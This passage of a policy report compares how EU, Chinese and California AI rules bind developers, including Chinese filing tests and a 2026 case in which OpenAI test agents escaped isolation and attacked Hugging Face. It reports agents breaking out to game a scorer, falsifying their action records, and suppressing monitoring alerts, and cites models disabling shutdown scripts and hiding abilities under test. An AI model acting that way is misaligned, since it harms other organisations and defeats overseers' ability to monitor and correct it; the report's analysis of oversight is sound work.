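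The Commission has some answers to this. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's systems is no longer confined to a laboratory. But real-world testing seems to mean planned trials of a product, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well. The Commission can also point out that at least one duty begins before release, because companies must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Code goes further and calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

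The Commission's case is strongest if the company later sells the model in Europe. Article 55 requires the company to have assessed the model's risks, and an escape during testing is relevant to that assessment. The AI Office can reasonably ask what happened and what the company changed. The Commission's case is less certain if the company never intends to sell the model. The Act's recitals, which guide how courts read it, exempt some models that a company uses purely internally, but they also support the Commission by stating that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The company could reply that recitals are not binding and that the Act's articles apply to companies that place models on the market.

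If the company won that argument, any company could keep its most capable model to itself and use it to automate AI research. Europeans would be exposed to the consequences if the model escaped or someone stole it, but the AI Office would have no clear right to inspect it beforehand. A model report on another product would give the Office some information, because it must describe how the company plans to use AI to develop its next models. SB 53 demands less elsewhere but is clearer on this point, because it expressly requires companies to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

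Limited releases fall between these cases. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted organisations and offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. Supplying a model to European customers could count as placing it on the market even if the public cannot buy it, but lending it to an agency for testing probably would not. The Commission's promise to obtain access to Mythos suggests it reads its powers broadly. If the two companies contest the current investigations, the EU's courts may have to decide whether that reading is correct.

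### The Digital Omnibus and the risk of reversal

The EU has already shown that it can postpone its own AI rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows governments still negotiating a third compromise text in March 2026. The changes were law by the end of July.

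The Omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most of these systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, a delay of a year. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

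The Commission's account mentions no delay for general-purpose models, and enforcement of the duties for those models began on the date set in the original Act. One likely reason is that it is easier to postpone a rule companies are still preparing for than to suspend one they already follow. The Council of the EU noted that the general-purpose duties already applied when legislators took up the proposal, while most of the high-risk rules did not. The original Act does, however, give models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

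The Omnibus is a mixed sign for the ministry. The duties the ministry cares about remained in place despite a serious effort to lighten the Act, and repealing them would require the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments to agree. But the same institutions changed other parts of the Act within about eight months, less time than a health ministry might need to replace its hospital software.

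In late 2026, pressure seemed to favour stricter enforcement. Uuk reports that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, and that Virkkunen cited the Hugging Face break-in as the kind of international incident likely to happen again. A trade dispute or a slow European economy could reverse this trend.

The Code is easier to weaken than the Act. Its drafters wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, to keep its measures current with the technology. A review could make the measures stricter, but it could also widen the exceptions for outside evaluators or lower the security minimum without a vote in Parliament. The ministry should therefore watch new editions of the Code as closely as amendments to the Act.

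## Chinese national AI safety standards and how they bind companies

In China a company usually needs the regulator's approval before it can offer a chatbot to the public. No leading Chinese developer has signed the EU Code, so a ministry assessing what restrains a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba has to look mainly at Chinese rules. These rules are strict, but they mostly concern what a chatbot says and contain very little about weapons, hacking or loss of control.

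China has no general AI law, and standards cover much of what a statute covers elsewhere. By August 2026 it had nearly 200 "key" AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

### How a voluntary standard acquires force

The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2017) divides national standards into mandatory (GB) and recommended (GB/T) ones. Companies must follow the mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" them to adopt the recommended ones. Under Article 25, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that does not meet a mandatory standard.

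Article 10 provides for mandatory standards to protect health, life, property and national security, among other things. A standard against models that help people make biological weapons would easily qualify, so the law already gives the government a way to bind companies on severe risks.

A recommended standard can also become binding on a company. A regulation may require a safety assessment, and officials may judge that assessment against the standard. A customer may write the standard into a contract. Companies can also bind themselves, because Article 27 requires them to announce which standards they follow and to meet those standards' technical requirements. A company that fails to meet those requirements is liable in civil law under Article 36. SB 53 similarly holds companies to what they have published.

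Article 26 should interest ministries in other countries most, because it requires exported products and services to meet the technical requirements in the contract. If a ministry's hospitals buy a Chinese AI service, they should therefore write the safeguards they want into the contract. Hospitals that download a free model don't have that option.

### One chatbot, from training data to approval

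The binding rule for chatbots is a regulation, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's main internet regulator, and six other agencies brought it into force on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a safety assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

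The Measures do not specify what the assessment should contain. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set this out in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document with less formal status than a recommended standard. An expanded version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect as recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 on 1 November 2025. It lists filing, testing and evaluation among the work it supports. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it, alongside universities and state bodies.

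A Chinese company building a general-purpose chatbot has to check a random sample of a website's content before collecting training data from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the site. It checks again after collecting the data, and filters everything before training begins.

Once the company has trained the model, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, which it should update at least monthly. It also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The standard gives these pass rates:

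| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
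| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so a company should not be able to reach the 90% pass rate just by adding a filter that deletes bad answers.

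Only the 90% figure appears in the main text. The other pass rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", so a company could in theory propose a different method. But it would have to persuade the officials who decide on its application, much as a company that declines to sign the EU Code has to persuade the Commission.

The company then applies to the CAC's office in its province, submitting its assessment, user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials also put questions to the model themselves. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were testing models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that the company had failed at first for unclear reasons, and that the whole process took months.

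If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC's headquarters for a final decision. An approved service gets a filing number and a place on a public list. A rejected company must fix the problems and reapply, and it cannot open the service to the public until it is approved.

This delay could deter a company far more than California's fines. In the earlier hypothetical example, a refusal, which the regulator could issue without going to court, would cost the company $800 million if it kept the model off the market for eight weeks. That is twice what the company gained by skipping a safeguard.

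Once a model is approved, the company must keep monitoring it and repeat its own assessment after any important update. The standard does not require the company to wait for officials to test the new version.

The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to that public, so a developer could probably use a powerful model internally, sell access only to foreigners, or publish the weights for download without filing. People in other countries might therefore use a Chinese model that no Chinese official has tested.

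### What a passing score allows

The 31 types of risk fall into five groups. The first contains threats to "socialist core values", including inciting subversion and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. No type deals specifically with building weapons, breaking into networks or escaping human control.

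Questions about making a virus could still come under "other content prohibited by laws", in the first group. But the pass rates average over all the risks. If the company has the minimum of 2,000 questions in its main bank and 50 are about making a virus, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 with working instructions would lose 2.5 percentage points, and the standard allows it to lose 10.

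The refusal test is stricter but has the same flaw. If 20 questions in a bank of 500 are of this type, a sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. The model could answer all 12 and still refuse the other 96% of the sample. An official who saw those answers would probably not approve the model, but the pass rate alone wouldn't require the official to reject it.

Averages make more sense for the harms the standard mainly addresses. Each discriminatory remark by a chatbot does limited damage, but a single correct set of instructions for a dangerous virus could be enough for a disaster. Unlike the EU Code's tests, the standard's tests also measure only how the model behaves with its safeguards in place.

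### A mandatory standard for labels

China's mandatory standard on AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a regulation on labelling. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, and embed hidden data in the file to identify the company that made it. The height of the characters in an image's label must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. A label at the start of a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds.

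Officials can check the labelling requirements with simple measurements of size and time, and companies cannot substitute a method they consider equally good. GB/T 45654 refers to the labelling rules and requires companies to meet them. The labelling standard has the firmest legal status of any Chinese AI standard, but it has little to do with the dangers that most concern the ministry. Although labels may help people recognise a faked video, they do not stop a model from helping a criminal gang write a cyberattack on a hospital.

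### Where severe risks appear

Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk most extensively in non-binding documents. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the framework is non-binding but may preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. The framework grades risks at five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, TC260 was recruiting experts for a national standard on grading AI applications.

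A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described loss of control much more concretely. It cites models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, and broke out of isolation into other organisations' systems to improve their scores. The last example closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in. The framework also warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement and that its development may outrun human control. It calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic risks, and an appendix covers how to manage AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

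Framework 3.0 also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models, which many Chinese companies publish, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. A filing system built around online services offers no good way to handle these problems.

央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report carried by China's national radio network, quotes Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the CAC. Wang said that regular professional testing of safeguards, and of hidden backdoors in open-source components, was a gap that urgently needed filling. Another expert described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators.

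The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but it introduces no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Emergency response guidelines issued by a standards body in September 2025 mention the risks of the most advanced models only briefly.

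More specific standards may follow. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and a state-backed testing institution has added severe risks to its safety benchmark. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. These would mostly cover everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also discusses limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. No finished national standard on loss of control or weapons appears to exist yet.

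| Text | Legal status | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Measures (2023) | Binding regulation | No specific tests |
| GB 45438-2025, labelling | Mandatory standard | None |
| GB/T 45654-2025, generative AI services | Recommended, but regulators use it in filing | No category for weapons, hacking or loss of control |
| Cybersecurity Law, AI article (2026) | Binding law, with no new duties for companies | General call to monitor risks |
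| Emergency response guidelines (2025) | Guidance | Brief mention |
| Governance Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance | Discussed, at length in 3.0 |
| Eight standards for agents (2026) | Proposals | Some controls on autonomy |

Chinese authorities disagree about how urgent these risks are. One major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping used the phrase "loss of control" about AI in a public speech, the first time he is known to have done so. Contributors to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, doubted that the phrase showed concern about AI systems with goals of their own. By September the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was also highlighting loss of control and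 AI's use in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

This concern has not yet changed daily practice much. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, found that AI companies treated safety largely as a compliance matter and that regulators focused on content. If both observations are right, companies will probably start testing seriously for severe risks when the regulator asks for the results.

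### Company pledges as raw material for standards

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for weaknesses before release, be more open about their models and support research on advanced risks. The commitments have no legal force and set no level of danger at which a company must stop.

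The alliance restated its safety pledges at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from this second round and that no Chinese company had fulfilled the commitments it signed at Seoul. A ministry should therefore not put much weight on the pledges alone.

The 2024 pledges could matter more as drafts of future standards. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state media that industry bodies can bring users and security companies together to write a group standard, and sometimes an industry or national one. The Standardization Law recognises group standards, and a company that announces it follows one can face civil claims if its services fall short. A pledge to "test models before release" could become enforceable this way if somebody first turned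 it into technical requirements. The companies would have a strong say in those requirements. DeepSeek, for example, signed the 2024 pledges and helped draft GB/T 45654.

### Does discretion make soft standards stricter or weaker?

After issuing its generative AI rules, the CAC did not rush to add more binding law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that it kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks instead. The CAC may not have needed more law, because a company seeking approval has to guess what officials will ask about, and the safest guess is everything the CAC has recently endorsed. The 2024 technical document gave companies a basis for their assessments well before it became a national standard. Framework 3.0 could affect how companies build agents in the same way, though it is not legally binding.

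One recent case may support this view. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. No Chinese standard required the delay, but the CAC was warning about severe risks at about the same time, so the company may have been anticipating the regulator's wishes. However, Anthropic held back Mythos without such a regulator, so Z.ai could equally have acted for its own reasons.

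The same discretion lets officials ask for less than the text requires without telling anyone. CSET's editors, introducing their translation of GB/T 45654, write that it is "unclear how enforceable" its stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, adds that China's political system does not aim to have independent regulators. If the leadership decided that a model was vital to competition with the United States, the CAC would be poorly placed to hold it back. Framework 3.0 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority".

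Changing the written rules takes a little more effort than overlooking a failed test. The State Council, China's cabinet, must approve a mandatory standard or authorise another body to do so. The standardisation authority can issue or revise a recommended standard alone. Agencies generally have to review their standards at least every five years, and must revise or repeal those that no longer suit economic needs or the technology. TC260 can rewrite its framework at any time and has done so every September since 2024. A foreign official can follow these changes by reading the new texts, but the texts would not show whether an official in Hangzhou had overlooked a failed test.

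Officials' discretion probably makes the rules on political content stricter, because an official who approves an embarrassing chatbot takes a personal risk. Discretion offers much less protection against weapons and hacking, because the standard contains no specific test for these risks that officials could apply strictly or waive.

The ministry's hypothetical chain of conditions shows how much this gap matters. Suppose that approval before launch gives Chinese regulators a 90% chance of detecting a breach and a 90% chance of punishing it, compared with 70% and 60% in the original example. If there is only a 10% chance that the rules cover the danger, they hold the company to its promise in about 7% of cases, and the ministry's confidence rises from 50% to 53%. With the original example's 80% chance of coverage, it would rise to about 76%. If officials then quietly waived the rules in half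 the cases where they would otherwise have worked, it would fall to about 63%, roughly the figure for the American-style law.

A severe-risk test in China's filing process would be worth having even if officials sometimes waived it. They have already written detailed, binding rules for a danger they take seriously. According to the University of Cologne, new rules for AI companions require a security assessment when a service launches, when its technology changes substantially, or when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The government could require a similar assessment when a model has a dangerous capability.

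### The promised AI law

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Such standards could reach development and internal use, which the 2023 Measures leave out. Wang also said the government would push developers to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities. The fullest account of these remarks is 周 (2026), *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？*, in the newspaper National Business Daily.

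Wang also promised that the government would review the rules periodically and quickly adjust any that no longer fit. It would give companies transition periods and support regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled trials that leave more room for mistakes. These are sensible ways to regulate a fast-changing technology, but they also give officials more chances to postpone or relax a safeguard. Wang did not say whether the government has to announce each adjustment, which the ministry would want to know.

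The same agency had already said on 31 July that it would speed up the law, according to *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, a brief report on the technology news site 钛媒体. The State Council had listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025. On 4 November 2026, the business magazine Caixin (财新网) noted in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that China still had no national law specifically on AI. Scholars have published several drafts, but no official draft or set of life-cycle standards appears to have been published by early December.

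*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that China would make its appeals for international cooperation more believable if it passed binding rules at least as strong as SB 53. China could meet that fairly low standard by requiring companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, and could go well beyond it by refusing approval to models that fail a test for severe risks. The clause on scope would matter most to a foreign ministry, because a law that covered only services for the Chinese public would still let a company publish a dangerous model's weights for the rest of the world to download.

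## What California's law did when OpenAI's agents broke into other systems

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The attack gave the ministry its first chance to see how a codified framework works in a serious incident. State officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta later sued the company, but the laws cited on the first page of the complaint are much older than SB 53.

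### The attack

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running hacking tests on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would grade them.

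The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

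METR's account is good evidence of what the agents did. Its investigators, who included a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and earlier incidents during training. The report therefore contains little about what OpenAI's managers knew or should have known, which a court would want to know.

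### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

On 10 August, state legislators held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told them that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

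Snow was clearly right on most parts of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The damage also seems to have been far below the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe under the act.

The harder question is whether the agents deceived OpenAI. This matters because deception is the only kind of incident that a company must report even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

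METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but OpenAI's staff would have read the same false records. The reporting duty has an exception only for tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, as covering any incident during an evaluation.

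The state's better argument is that the incident did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Access to five datasets is far less harmful than 50 deaths. But 700 agents attacked another company for days without their developer noticing, and a similar attack on a hospital network could kill people, so it is unclear whether the incident showed such a risk. Snow testified 16 days before METR published its findings about the falsified records, so the Office may not have known about them.

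A later disclosure looks closer to the kind of deception that companies must report. According to Boone, OpenAI said in early October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That internal use would make the exception for tests harder to invoke. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported this to the state.

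A duty to report the Hugging Face attack would not have brought the news out sooner, because OpenAI announced the attack 10 days after it began and SB 53 normally allows 15 days from discovery. The duty would have been more useful for incidents that companies did not disclose. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to one such incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident either.

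In 2025, California's legislators narrowed the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm, according to Winshell, while New York's bill at the time also covered incidents with only the potential for serious harm. New York's final law closely follows California's list of incidents, so it probably would not have covered this attack either.

### Models in testing and OpenAI's own framework

SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a model can qualify before its release. But most of the law's duties depend on the model's release or its extensive use within the developer's company.

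The act does not settle whether its duties for internal use apply during testing. OpenAI could argue that these duties have not yet begun, because a company tests a model to decide whether to use it. Bonta could reply that running tens of thousands of agents is extensive use by any ordinary meaning of the term.

Even if the act covers tests, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke its framework. Two promises in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* look relevant. The company says that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in a closed environment with few outside connections. It also says that it continuously monitors the environments where it keeps its frontier models. But the agents reached the internet, and OpenAI found out about the attack from its victim.

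An ordinary reader would probably say that OpenAI had broken these promises, but its lawyers would have several answers. The company did have a sandbox, and the framework doesn't promise that nothing will escape from one. The sentence about sandboxing appears in a list of measures against insider threats, in a section mainly about protecting models from theft. The framework's risk process applies to models OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

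That last answer could cause OpenAI a different problem. If SB 53 requires a framework to address extensive internal use, and OpenAI's covers such use only in some cases, Bonta could argue that the framework itself does not comply with the law. Until a court decides, a ministry cannot safely read "sandboxed" in a company's framework as a promise that its test models will stay in the sandbox.

### Two proposals for a stronger law

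In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law extended to models in training or evaluation, and it wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposed definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could both bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but an agent's takeover of a public website might not if the agent reached nothing confidential. The definition would not cover the false tip about an unsolved murder that, according to Philadelphia officials, an Anthropic model submitted. A ministry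 more worried about disruption than stolen data should want a broader definition.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks the state should have enacted the stronger bill. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it could be triggered in several ways. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the state could by now have been setting up mandatory audits.

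The point about audits is persuasive, even though Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May, and an auditor who asked about the test environment might have pressed the company to fix it before July. SB 1047's shutdown requirement would probably have helped less, because a company has to know about an attack before it can switch off the models responsible.

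Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The legislature can update it, but the Department of Technology's yearly advice does not change the law by itself. The attack happened in July, and any amendment will have to come from the session that began in December.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. His office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, about four months after the attack.

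California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The company allegedly removed safeguards from experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it closely monitored its tests and ran them in secure sandboxes.

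The number of incidents may matter as much as the attack itself. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

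OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general's office, according to Boone. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar break-ins, which supports his point about the industry. But that is a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about how well it was handling the problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

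The first page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which deals with public nuisances (interference with rights that a community shares). That page does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still be relevant to the case because California courts allow a plaintiff to treat the breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

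Bonta had good reasons to prefer the older laws. SB 53 provides only for fines, whereas this suit asks for court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. A claim under SB 53 would also face the arguments about whether the law covers tests and what OpenAI's framework promised. The older law on deception is broader than SB 53, which bans false statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. OpenAI could dispute whether SB 53 covers a general assurance about its test environments.

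| | SB 53 | Bonta's suit under older law |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must show | A broken framework, a missing report or document, or a banned statement | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice, or a public nuisance |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| Court order to change practices | Not provided in the act's framework chapter | Requested |
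| Surrender of profits | Not provided in that chapter | Requested |

The fines could be tiny or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court would have to find 160,000 violations to reach $400 million, the value of skipping a safeguard in the ministry's earlier example, which is conceivable only if it counted something like each customer OpenAI misled. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models, or making it give up profits, could easily cost the company more than the fines.

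Other officials also turned to general laws. In a letter of 4 August, a group of state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The group believed that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). By October there were also reports of an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

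Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, used it to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to control their models and asks a court to intervene. This claim is much more ambitious than Bonta's because it challenges how the whole industry develops AI.

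### Claims that OpenAI broke its framework

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, had already accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Midas said the framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

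OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on indirect ones.

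Calvin and other critics thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI's defence would be more convincing if it had clarified the rule before it had a model to release. The dispute shows how a company can weaken a promise by reinterpreting it, without formally changing its framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the release appears to have followed.

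Three months later OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its document for complying with California's law. It has no equivalent of the disputed rule and promises only "appropriate" mitigations. If the Preparedness Framework was the binding document in February, OpenAI has since replaced it with a less strict one for legal purposes. Bonta could argue that both are binding, because the newer document describes the two together as OpenAI's practices.

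In September Midas alleged at least three more violations, over the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found that none of the system cards for these releases gave the risk tiers described in the new framework. The omission mattered most for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a category. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

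The wording of OpenAI's framework weakens the complaint about missing tiers. The framework says OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it does not clearly promise to publish the tier for each model. But it does say the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new model. If OpenAI published nothing about loss of control for these models, Midas would have a stronger case under that requirement than with its complaint about tiers.

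Midas has also found problems at other companies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 update to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but the company first pointed to its evaluations of the older model. It later said it had carried out additional evaluations.

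Gallagher's account of Anthropic is more troubling for a foreign reader. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher says that this framework sets out risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the company's more detailed promises stayed in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If so, the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was never in the document that SB 53 made binding.

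Two leading companies have therefore put some of their promises in a legal document and others in a voluntary one. A careful lawyer would recommend this, since a company that puts its most ambitious promises in the legal document risks a fine for missing them. The result fits Abbott and colleagues' distinction between obligation and precision well, because the binding documents are vaguer than the voluntary ones.

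These claims all come from a group that campaigns for stricter rules and chose which releases to examine. Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of whether companies comply with SB 53. Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks were still limited. *Silent Revision* (2026) deals with the narrower problem of how to measure undisclosed changes that companies make to their frameworks. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

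### How the ministry should revise its estimate

The ministry's original example gave the law an 80% chance of covering the danger it feared. That now looks much too high for a model that escapes during testing. If the chance is 20% and the other probabilities stay the same, the share of cases in which SB 53 holds the company to its promise falls from 27.2% to 6.8%. The law then adds half of that, or 3.4 percentage points, to the ministry's 50% confidence in the pledge alone, down from 13.6 points. The attack gives less reason to change the 80% figure for misuse of a released model.

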